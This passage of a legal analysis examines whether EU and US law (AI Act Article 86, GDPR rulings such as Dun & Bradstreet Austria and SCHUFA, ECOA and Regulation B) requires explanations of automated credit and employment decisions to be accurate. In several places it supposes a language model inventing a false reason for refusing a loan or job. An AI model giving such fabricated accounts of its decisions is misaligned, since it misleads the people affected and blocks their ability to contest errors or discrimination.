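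A lender that uses a general-purpose language model to read files and refuse loans is in a different position. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, which depends on the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documentation. The supplier of a general chatbot may never have intended it for credit scoring. Under Article 25, a company that gives such a system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The lender would then have to write the documentation for a model that it did not build and whose explanations of its own decisions may not be faithful.

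### Notices that an AI is involved

People can't ask for an explanation if they don't know that an AI system was involved. Article 26(11) therefore requires deployers of Annex III systems to inform people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that this duty is broader than Article 86 because it also covers decisions without a significant effect. Recital 93 adds that deployers should mention the right to an explanation, and Hospes and colleagues recommend treating this as part of the duty. If a deployer stays silent but there are objective signs that it used a high-risk system, Wendehorst and Dorffner would require it to give some account of how it reached its decision.

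Article 50 applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of chatbots and similar products to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). It also requires providers to mark AI-generated text and other content as artificial in a machine-readable way.

Neither duty requires what the system writes to be true. A lending chatbot could comply with Article 50 by identifying itself as an AI and marking its text as machine-generated, even if it invented its reason for refusing a loan. The false reason might still break another law, because Article 2(9) of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, leaves EU consumer protection law intact.

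### Exceptions and overlap with other rights

Article 86(2) allows exceptions under EU law, or under national law that complies with EU law. Article 86(3) could matter more, because it limits the right to cases where no other EU law already provides it.

Hospes and colleagues conclude that a person can use Article 86 alongside the GDPR, because the GDPR does not expressly require a company to explain the system's role. The drafting history is again evidence against this reading. Under Parliament's version, the right applied regardless of the GDPR's provisions, but the final text replaced this with the limit in Article 86(3). The words "only to the extent" suggest a compromise in which Article 86 covers whatever the other law does not.

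Article 86 may add very little for consumer loans, because the Consumer Credit Directive's right to an explanation also applies when an employee took part in the decision. It probably adds more for job applicants, students and people claiming benefits, who have no equally specific right when a human makes the final decision.

### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) had postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. These sections include the classification rules in Article 6, the provider's duties in Article 13 and the deployer's duties in Article 26. Article 86, in Chapter IX, was not postponed.

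Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendment left some provisions on their existing schedule. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also identifies the postponed requirements as those in Sections 1 to 3. Annex III has applied since 2 August 2026 too, so a court could already check whether it lists credit scoring.

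The opposing argument is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that Article 6 makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. If Article 6 does not apply until December 2027, Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the postponed provisions as "defining the legal framework for high-risk AI systems". That description fits this reading but does not address Article 86. The literal reading would also have the odd result that a lender must explain a system before the system's provider has to document it and before anyone has to tell applicants that the lender uses it.

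The Commission does not appear to have published a view on the question, which may matter less than it seems because of Article 111(2), the rule for older systems. If a high-risk system reached the market before the date on which Chapter III applies, the Act covers its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. For Annex III systems, that date appears to be 2 December 2027, so every scoring system in use today would fall under this rule. On this wording, no private lender has to comply with Article 86 before December 2027, even if the article is formally in force.

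A lender that buys a system in November 2027 and does not change its design might never have to comply. The European Union's recitals extend the exemption to later copies of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. Lenders retrain their scoring models, and an applicant could argue that retraining is a significant change, but the Act does not settle this. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

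A court could read Article 111(2) as covering only product requirements such as certification, which seem to be the recitals' main focus, and not Article 86. This reading would protect applicants better, but it is hard to reconcile with the text, which refers to "this Regulation" as a whole and expressly sets apart only Article 5, on prohibited practices. For now, a refused applicant has a safer claim under the GDPR or the national law that implements the Consumer Credit Directive.

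### Penalties and the first court references

Article 99 sets maximum fines for breaches of particular articles, but Article 86 is not one of them. A deployer that breaches Article 26 or Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two. The 2026 amendment added some duties under Article 25 to the list but did not add Article 86. Article 99(5) sets a maximum fine for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, but the Act sets none for misleading a person who was refused a loan.

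Wendehorst and Dorffner stress that Article 99(1) requires every member state to provide effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act, including breaches of Article 86. These penalties can include fines, but the amount will depend on the country. Wendehorst and Dorffner add that if a deployer also failed to inform people under Article 26(11), an authority could count the missing explanation as an aggravating factor when it sets the fine for that failure.

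A person can also sue. In Wendehorst and Dorffner's analysis of Austrian law, a deployer breaches Article 86 if it gives no explanation, or gives one late or improperly. A false explanation presumably counts as improper. The person can keep demanding a proper one, but damages are harder to get. She would have to prove that the breach stopped her from challenging the refusal and that the challenge would have succeeded. Without a faithful explanation, she may lack the evidence to prove either.

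Bulgarian courts have referred questions involving Article 86 to the Court of Justice. Hospes and colleagues mention the first reference, *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), a November 2024 case involving a mobile phone company. Another, C-245/25, followed in 2025. Both predate the Act's general application in August 2026, and the Court can decline to answer questions that do not affect the outcome of the case. Neither is therefore certain to produce a ruling on whether an explanation under Article 86 must be faithful.

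## American laws on the stated reasons for a refusal

American credit law expressly requires a lender's stated reasons to be the ones it actually used, whereas a court would have to infer that requirement from most of the European laws. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 statute against discrimination in lending. In 1976, Congress added a requirement to give reasons. The Act requires "specific reasons", and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, requires the "principal reason(s)". The word "accurately" appears in the official interpretation of Regulation B, which is now the responsibility of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

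### What the notice must contain

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account or worsens its terms. A lender does not meet this duty by writing only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

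The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* gives the details. Comment 9(b)(2)-2 requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Under Comment 9(b)(2)-4, a lender using a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The comment gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender may not replace with a reason that seems more sensible, such as "insufficient income".

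Under Comment 9(b)(2)-3, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Listing only the factors is therefore lawful, and it is safer than sending a letter in which a language model also explains, incorrectly, how each factor counted.

Comment 9(b)(2)-5 lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons and gives two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The first method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum needed to pass, and the second uses the average for all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

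The two methods can produce different main reasons for the same refusal. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for payment history and 15 for card use. Applicants near the pass mark average 30 and 25 on these factors, while all applicants average 25 and 35. Payment history has the larger shortfall under the first method (20 points against 10), but card use has the larger shortfall under the second (20 against 15), so a lender that gave only one reason could defend either.

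Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score, as it does on a traditional scorecard. But the lending app's applicant had a short history and high card use, which raised her risk only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the rules that settles how to rank factors with a joint effect. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values. The applicant's best argument is that the message left out a principal reason. The lender did not have to stop at two of her four reasons, because the interpretation sets no number and only advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

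When employees take part in the decision, the source of the reasons depends on the stage at which the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage but an employee refused her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If an employee refused her after a borderline score, the reasons must draw on both. These rules work fairly well for lenders that keep the two stages separate, but less well when an employee reads the file with the score beside it and cannot tell how much the score mattered.

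A language model that reads an applicant's file and refuses the loan does not fit well into Regulation B's categories. The regulation treats any method that is not a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", but the comment on judgmental systems refers to factors reviewed by "the person making the decision". The lender would still have to meet the general requirement of accuracy, so it would need to know which factors the model used, and the model's own account would be weak evidence of this.

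If a lender used a credit score in refusing an applicant, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of credit inquiries. These factors only explain the score, so disclosing them does not satisfy the ECOA's requirement to give reasons for the refusal.

### Why Congress wanted reasons

The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments gave two purposes, which the Fifth Circuit's *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983) quotes at length. One was to deter discrimination, because lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to refuse someone for an unlawful reason. The other was to educate applicants, who would learn where their credit fell short and have a chance to correct any wrong information the lender had relied on.

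Deterrence and education both depend on the lender giving its real reasons. Having to state reasons would do little to deter a lender that could make them up, and an applicant can't correct an error that the notice hides. But when space is short, the two purposes favour different notices. A notice meant to deter would list the factors that most influenced the decision, including things the applicant cannot change, while one meant to educate would list what she could usefully fix or check, which in the lending app's case was her card use. The interpretation does not rank one purpose above the other.

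### The circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. It concluded that the ECOA applies to every credit decision, whatever the technology, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A lender may not use a model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. An endnote describes post hoc explanations as approximations of the model. Lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, which the endnote warns may be impossible for some models.

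The sample form in Regulation B has a checklist of common reasons, and Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2024) warned lenders against ticking the closest one if it was not the real one. If a model refused someone because of her profession, stating the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of what it pays. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped probably could not write just "purchasing history", and might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

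The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives general reasons, mainly that guidance should reduce the burden on companies and that the agency was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require. The notice does not criticise the reasoning of either circular, and it calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

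The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that publishes manuals for consumer lawyers, advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents (NCLC 2025). It pointed out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations had not changed. This matters because the circulars mostly restated rules from elsewhere. For example, the warning against ticking the closest reason comes from the official comments on the sample forms. The endnote on validation has no such source in the comments on notices. A court could still find the endnote persuasive, since a lender that never checks its explanations can hardly know that they "accurately describe" anything, but the court would have to reach that conclusion itself.

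In April 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B. The final rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It ended liability under the regulation for disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for particular groups. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule left the duty to give reasons in place.

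A second rule followed on 1 May. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, it cut back the data that lenders must report on small business loans, removing the reasons for denial among other items. Lenders must still give small businesses their reasons, but regulators will lose records they could have searched for patterns, such as a lender giving nearly everyone the same reason.

### How courts have treated inaccurate notices

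In *Fischl*, General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC) refused a car loan to Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old homeowner with two sales jobs. He had applied in 1980 to borrow $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW. GMAC's form letter gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient", but its credit supervisor had decided that Fischl's credit history was too short and that he had never kept up monthly payments as large as the ones on this loan. The credit report that GMAC had used wrongly listed one of Fischl's current jobs as a past one and a good account at Sears as an inquiry. Although GMAC had relied on the report, it marked the letter's section on outside sources "disclosure inapplicable".

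The trial court ruled for GMAC, partly because the letter's wording resembled an item on the official checklist. The appeals court reversed, calling the stated reason "misleading, or at best excessively vague", because a combination of factors had led to the refusal and Fischl could not have worked out what they were. GMAC's staff gave him better reasons when he telephoned, but that did not make the letter adequate.

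Other courts have been more lenient. In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), heard in the federal district court for the Eastern District of Missouri, a department store had refused Sara Higgins a credit card and cited, among other things, "type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references". It meant that she had only a savings account and no major bank card or petrol card. The judge called the question close but accepted these reasons. He declined to follow *Fischl* because the official interpretation does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted. He wrote that he would probably have ruled against the store without the regulations.

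That reasoning relied on deference to the agency that wrote the regulations. In 2024, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves, so a court today might give the official interpretation less weight. But the court could not ignore the interpretation, because Congress expressly authorised the regulations and the ECOA protects lenders who follow the official interpretation.

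Both disputes concerned vague reasons that had some connection to the real ones. A wholly invented reason should be an easier legal case, since no reading of the interpretation covers a factor the lender never considered, but it would be harder to discover. Fischl telephoned and learned the real reasons from the people who had refused him. An applicant who telephones a lending app may reach a chatbot that repeats the letter or invents a new reason.

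### Remedies and defences

A person who receives an unlawful notice can sue for actual damages, which the Fifth Circuit has said may include financial loss, injury to credit reputation, and mental anguish or embarrassment. Fischl had quickly found a cheaper loan at a bank, so his financial loss was probably small. Courts can also award punitive damages without proof of actual damage if the lender acted maliciously or in reckless disregard of the law. The 1976 amendments capped punitive damages at $10,000 for an individual and, for a class action, at $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, according to a summary of the bill in the Ford Library's files (1976). A successful plaintiff can also recover attorney's fees.

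These caps are low for a large lender, and $10,000 is worth much less than it was in 1976. A lender that sends a million letters with the wrong reason faces at most $500,000 in punitive damages in a class action, or 50 cents a letter. Actual damages are uncapped, but each applicant would have to prove hers.

One possible defence is section 706(e) of the ECOA, which protects a lender that acts in good faith in conformity with an official interpretation. The CFPB's *Supplement I* confirms that its comments count as official interpretations. A lender could rely on this defence if it chose its reasons by one of the two example methods, but not if it copied a misleading item from the checklist, as the GMAC case shows.

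Regulation B also excuses an inadvertent error in a notice, such as a clerical mistake or computer malfunction, if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it and corrects it once discovered. A lender might argue that a language model's invented reason was a malfunction. This argument could succeed for a rare failure that got past serious checks, but it should fail if the lender trusted the model without running even basic automatic checks.

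Another defence covers notices that a third party sends when an application goes to several lenders. A lender is not liable for the third party's mistake if it supplied accurate information on time and kept reasonable procedures to prevent violations. This defence probably does not extend to a software supplier that writes letters for a single lender. Even if it did, it would protect only a lender that sent the supplier the true reasons, which the supplier then misstated. It would not protect a lender whose scoring model produced the wrong reason codes, because that lender would not have supplied accurate information.

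### False reasons as evidence of discrimination

Federal law does not generally require private employers to tell job applicants why they were rejected, but a false reason can help prove discrimination. The leading case is *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000). The company fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, and blamed errors in the attendance records he kept. Reeves produced evidence that he had kept them properly, and a jury found age discrimination. An appeals court overturned the verdict, but the Supreme Court sided with Reeves.

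In such cases, the employee usually first presents basic evidence that raises a presumption of discrimination, for instance that he was qualified and that the employer replaced him with someone much younger. The employer must then produce evidence of a lawful reason. If it does, the employee can try to show that the reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one. *Reeves* held that the basic evidence and proof that the stated reason is false can together be enough for a jury to find discrimination. But an employer can still win if, for example, the evidence clearly shows some other lawful reason for its decision.

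The Court gave two grounds for the inference, and they apply differently to a machine. The first is that people who lie about a decision often have something to hide. Suppose hiring software rejects an applicant, and a language model writes her a rejection letter citing a lack of management experience, although her CV lists ten years of it. The model may have produced a typical rejection reason without anyone intending to hide anything. Many courts also ask whether the employer honestly believed its stated reason, even if it was wrong, and a recruiter who trusted the letter might meet that test.

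The second ground is that the employer is in the best position to know its real reason, so if the one it gives proves false, discrimination may be the most likely explanation left. An employer that relied on opaque software may not know the real reason either. Saying so would weaken the inference that it lied, but the employer must still produce evidence of a lawful reason, and not knowing why the software rejected the applicant doesn't count as one. If it produces nothing else, the presumption of discrimination stands, and the applicant wins if the court accepts her basic evidence. The employer would be in a much stronger position if it had records of what the software weighed.

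Courts have often applied the same steps to lending, though the Seventh Circuit declined to do so in *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998). The 2026 rule makes evidence of intent more important because the CFPB no longer recognises liability for unintended effects. An applicant who suspects discrimination now has to show that the lender treated her differently because of, say, her race, and a notice that gives a reason she can prove false could be some of her better evidence.

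### Colorado and California

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, extends a duty similar to the ECOA's to employment, housing, insurance and several other fields. When a high-risk AI system makes, or is a substantial factor in, a decision against someone, the deployer must disclose the principal reason or reasons. It must also state how and to what degree the system contributed, and the types and sources of data the system used. The person can correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible.

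The 2024 text does not expressly require the reasons to be accurate, but a court could fairly easily read it that way, because a factor that played no part in a decision cannot be a principal reason for it. The person refused could not sue under the Act, however, because it leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. In 2025, under pressure to rewrite the Act, legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. The wording that binds companies now may therefore differ from the 2024 text.

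California's privacy regulator completed the state's rules in September 2025. As adopted, they give businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply. A consumer can then ask for an explanation of the technology's logic that lets her understand how it processed her information to produce a result about her. She can also ask how the business used that result. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a lender or employer with meaningful human review can avoid them, much as it can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

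These rules do not separately require the explanation to be accurate either, although describing logic the technology did not use would not explain how it processed anyone's information. They would add little for the lending app's applicant, because California's privacy statute exempts most of the personal data that federal financial privacy law covers. They would add more for a job applicant, because the ECOA does not apply to hiring.

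## Court rulings and fines over explanations of automated decisions

Courts and regulators have mostly acted against companies for explaining too little, and hardly ever for giving a false explanation. A vague explanation is easy to spot, but outsiders can rarely prove that one is false because they would have to compare it with the system that made the decision. A dispute over a cheap phone contract in Vienna came closest to such a comparison. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in that case that an explanation must describe what the company actually did, but left it unclear how the customer could check.

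### When a credit score counts as the decision

Often one company scores a customer and another refuses her, as in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had turned down an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method, but treated the weights as a trade secret and said its clients made the decisions.

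The CJEU held that calculating SCHUFA's credit score is an automated decision under the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender would have to explain the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her.

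The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. In OQ's case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A lender that approves a third of applicants with low scores would be a harder case, and the people it refuses cannot see its approval rates.

Regulators have since applied the judgment. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without their consent, according to datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The ban applies to the scoring itself, whether or not anyone explained the score truthfully.

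### The phone contract in Vienna

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her finances automatically and found them not good enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, arguing that it could withhold further information as a trade secret.

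The agency had told CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". This gave her no way to work out how the agency had reached the score. If an agency counts age, address and sex for a third each, a customer still does not know how many points it gives for being 30 or for living on her street, and those points determine whether her score is high or low.

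In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had breached the GDPR by not giving CK enough information to understand her score, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't. The ruling became final, but the agency told CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already done enough.

CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court. The court noticed that the information the agency had given CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford even 10 euros a month. It saw clear indications that the agency's information was "contrary to the facts". The court reasoned that if customers had no way to check such information, any company could supply incorrect information and the right to receive it would be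 useless.

The score that CK received and the score that the operator used may have been calculated separately. If so, the agency could have given CK an accurate explanation of a score that had nothing to do with the operator's decision to refuse her.

### The expert's proposal for checking the explanation

The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the agency had to disclose. The expert's minimum list included the mathematical formula and the personal data behind each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex. It also included the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. For example, everyone aged 25 to 30 might receive the same value for age.

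CK also needed a way to check whether all this was true, so the expert proposed that the agency give her a list of scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024) describes the list as covering at least 25 comparable cases from about the same time, none of them anonymised. It is the opinion of the Advocate General, an adviser who proposes an answer before the CJEU's judges rule.

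Someone with the formula and the list could recalculate the other customers' scores. If the formula gave 70 for a customer the agency had scored at 30, the agency had disclosed the wrong formula or left something out. It is easy to invent a formula that fits one person's score, but much harder to invent one that also fits 25 others.

One weakness of the proposal is that the agency would compile the list itself and could leave out awkward cases. Another is that CK would see other people's personal data. The Vienna court asked whether only a court or authority should see that data. Richard de la Tour did not think the GDPR requires companies to hand over data about third parties, but he thought anonymised examples of similar cases could help a customer understand her own.

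### What the CJEU required

The Vienna court asked, among other things, whether information is "meaningful" only if the customer can determine whether the decision "was actually based on the information provided". The CJEU answered in February 2025 that the customer has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The company cannot refuse on the grounds that its system is complicated.

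According to the CJEU, a company does not meet this duty merely by sending the customer a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This makes the expert's list less useful to CK, who would have needed the formula to check the rest. But the court ruled only that a formula is not enough. Richard de la Tour thought a company could volunteer its algorithm if it added an explanation the customer could understand.

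Under the judgment, the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the company used them. The press release is not binding, but a company probably could not explain its procedure without describing how it used the data.

The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. This would suit the lending app's applicant well, because it could direct her to her card use. She could test it by paying down her cards and applying again, although the lender might have changed its model by then. CK could not test an explanation this way, because she could not change her date of birth.

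### Whether the customer can check

The CJEU did not directly say whether the customer must be able to check the explanation. It merged that question with two broader ones about what makes information meaningful. CK's separate right to check her personal data does not let her check the explanation, because confirming that the agency has her date of birth right would not tell her how it affected her score.

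Richard de la Tour argued in his opinion that the information must let the customer verify that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The CJEU left this argument out of its judgment. The omission looks deliberate, because the court adopted a statement from the preceding paragraph of his opinion that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation.

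On a more generous reading, the CJEU expected the right of access to provide some protection against inaccurate explanations. It said that if the contradiction arose because the agency had not given CK the profile it made for the phone operator, she could obtain that profile. The agency would also have to explain how it reached the profile's result and why that result differed from the score it had told her. The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to establish whether the two really differed.

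With access to the real profile, a customer could detect an explanation that contradicts the result, such as a description of excellent finances for someone rated as unable to pay 10 euros. An explanation that gives the right result but the wrong cause could be harder to detect, because the profile might look the same whether CK's score was lowered by her address, as the agency claimed, or by her age. The judgment therefore gives customers a right to a true explanation, but does not clearly give them the evidence they would need to check it.

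### Trade secrets

The agency could not rely on trade secrecy as an absolute ground for refusing an explanation. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business or trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see.

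The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court could use this material to check that the company's explanation was accurate. In its answer, the CJEU mentioned only the weighing of interests. A judge who has the formula could presumably notice a mismatch with the explanation, but the CJEU did not tell judges to check for one.

The procedure also begins only when a company claims it has something to protect. A company that invents a convincing reason for a decision and claims no secret would not have to hand anything over. Supervisory authorities can demand information under their general powers of investigation, but they would first need some reason to doubt the explanation.

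The case went back to the Vienna Administrative Court, which has to decide what the agency must tell CK. That court does not appear to have published a final decision. When the CJEU ruled, CK had already waited more than five years since the judgment that found the agency in breach.

### The German rulings of October 2026

In September 2026, Janal wrote in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that German civil courts had mostly kept their existing positions after the CJEU's judgments and found new arguments for them. On 21 October 2026, Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), decided four cases in which people had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their scores.

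Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that SCHUFA had sent the claimants their stored data and tables of the scores it had passed on over the previous year. The tables also listed the types of data used, with a risk rating for each. The claimants wanted to know the method behind the tables, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden had largely agreed with them. The BGH set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing.

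The written reasons for the ruling are better for consumers than the result suggests, although SCHUFA presented it as a victory. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other, if the score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with the person. It can't refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. The CJEU's answer in the Vienna case did not mention weights, although Richard de la Tour's opinion did.

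Weights would not always be enough. SCHUFA's types of data include credit use and length of credit history, and separate weights for these could not show a joint effect like the one in the lending app's model, even if the agency calculated them honestly.

A claimant must first show that the score was decisive, which is difficult without seeing the lender's files. The BGH named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) calls the BGH's solution the lightning and thunder rule. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows promptly, a court will presume that the score caused the refusal. The presumption helps people find out who owes them an explanation, but not whether the explanation they receive is true.

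Hubrig objects that people can now find out how the system works only after it has harmed them. This is a reasonable criticism of the policy, but the BGH had a fairly strong basis for its position. The GDPR guarantees information about the logic only for automated decisions, and under the SCHUFA judgment a score that nobody has used is not an automated decision.

The same reasoning creates a problem with SCHUFA's "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers who ask about themselves. Rijo reports that the BGH doubted whether the right to an explanation covers this score. People could therefore study and even improve the one score they know about without learning how SCHUFA calculates the scores it sends to lenders. CK may have had the same problem in Vienna.

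The four cases concern letters from 2023 and a scoring model that SCHUFA has been replacing since spring 2026. A new scoring provision in Germany's data protection act also took effect on 20 November. The rehearing in Dresden could still matter for the accuracy of explanations. The parties disagree about how much each type of data affects the scores, so the judges may have to consider whether SCHUFA's description is correct as well as whether it is detailed enough.

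### A pending case on payment methods

The CJEU has yet to decide whether smaller refusals, such as not letting a customer pay by invoice, count as automated decisions. In August 2025 Austria's supreme court, the Oberster Gerichtshof, referred a dispute between a consumer association and the mail-order company Universal Versand (C-568/25). The company receives 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month, and about nine in ten of these customers pay by invoice or in instalments. When a new customer chooses either method, the company automatically checks her with a credit agency. If the agency doesn't know her or rates her red, the company accepts only a credit card or PayPal. It passes yellow ratings to an employee and accepts orders with a green rating.

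The first question is whether refusing a payment method has legal or similarly significant effects on the customer. In *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2025), the Dutch translation of its reference, the Oberster Gerichtshof leans towards no, provided the customer has other reasonable ways to pay. The consumer association compares the refusal of instalments with the refusal of a loan. If the CJEU finds no such effects, the GDPR's guarantee of information about the logic behind a decision would not cover these refusals. A false reason given at the checkout would then be unlawful only if it breached another rule, such as the GDPR's general duty of fairness or consumer law.

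The Oberster Gerichtshof also asks whether the company or the customer must prove which types of data the company collected and whether those data are suitable for predicting default. The company says it needs the automated check to conclude contracts, and that its internal rating uses data such as a customer's address, age and choice of products. It also says that customers who pay for their e-mail service default less often than those who use a free one. Customers who had to prove these points would need evidence about a system that only the company can inspect. Putting the burden on the company would give it a good reason to keep records, which could also show whether its explanations were true.

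### Drivers and a hidden account in Amsterdam

Dutch courts have dealt with companies whose reasons were too vague to contest. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud, but its messages did not make clear what the drivers had allegedly done. Uber said the decisions were not fully automated because employees had reviewed the cases.

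The court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as automated and Uber had to explain them. It also rejected the argument that trade secrets justified not explaining them. This is one of the few cases in which a court has rejected a company's description of how it reached a decision, but the court did so because Uber had not proved its claim and did not find that Uber had lied.

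Ola had to explain how it used fraud scores and profiles of drivers' earnings. Earlier in the same case, in 2021, the Amsterdam District Court had ruled that drivers must receive enough information about automated pay deductions to check that Ola had processed their data correctly and lawfully. This requirement goes further than the CJEU's later judgment, but the District Court did not say how a driver could test Ola's answer.

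In October 2023 the District Court held that Uber had incurred 584,000 euros in penalties by not fully complying with the Court of Appeal's order to provide information. That is more than either of the German fines, but it too was imposed for disclosing too little.

*Mekić v. X*, which the Amsterdam District Court decided in July 2024, concerned X's restriction of a user's account. Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, had posted about the European Commission's campaign for a law against child sexual abuse material. X then made his account harder to find without telling him, a practice known as shadowbanning. When he asked what had happened, X first sent generic replies and later said that its automated system had linked his post to child sexual exploitation.

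In two rulings, the court found that X had breached the Digital Services Act by not giving Mekić a proper statement of reasons, and that the GDPR entitled him to information about the automated decision. X's system was plainly wrong about the post, which discussed a proposed law, but Mekić could only point out the error once he knew about it. X's later explanation may well have accurately described why the system acted, because a system that looks for abuse material could easily react to a post about abuse material.

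### The Houston teachers

A US federal court addressed checking more directly than the CJEU did. The Houston school district rated teachers with "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher's students improved compared with a statistical model's prediction. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with secret software, and teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The teachers' union sued the district, and the court ruled on the main claims in May 2017.

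The US Constitution requires public bodies to follow a fair procedure before taking away a job to which someone has a legal claim. Earlier rulings in that region had established that a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information available to them. The union's expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much better access to the software than a teacher would.

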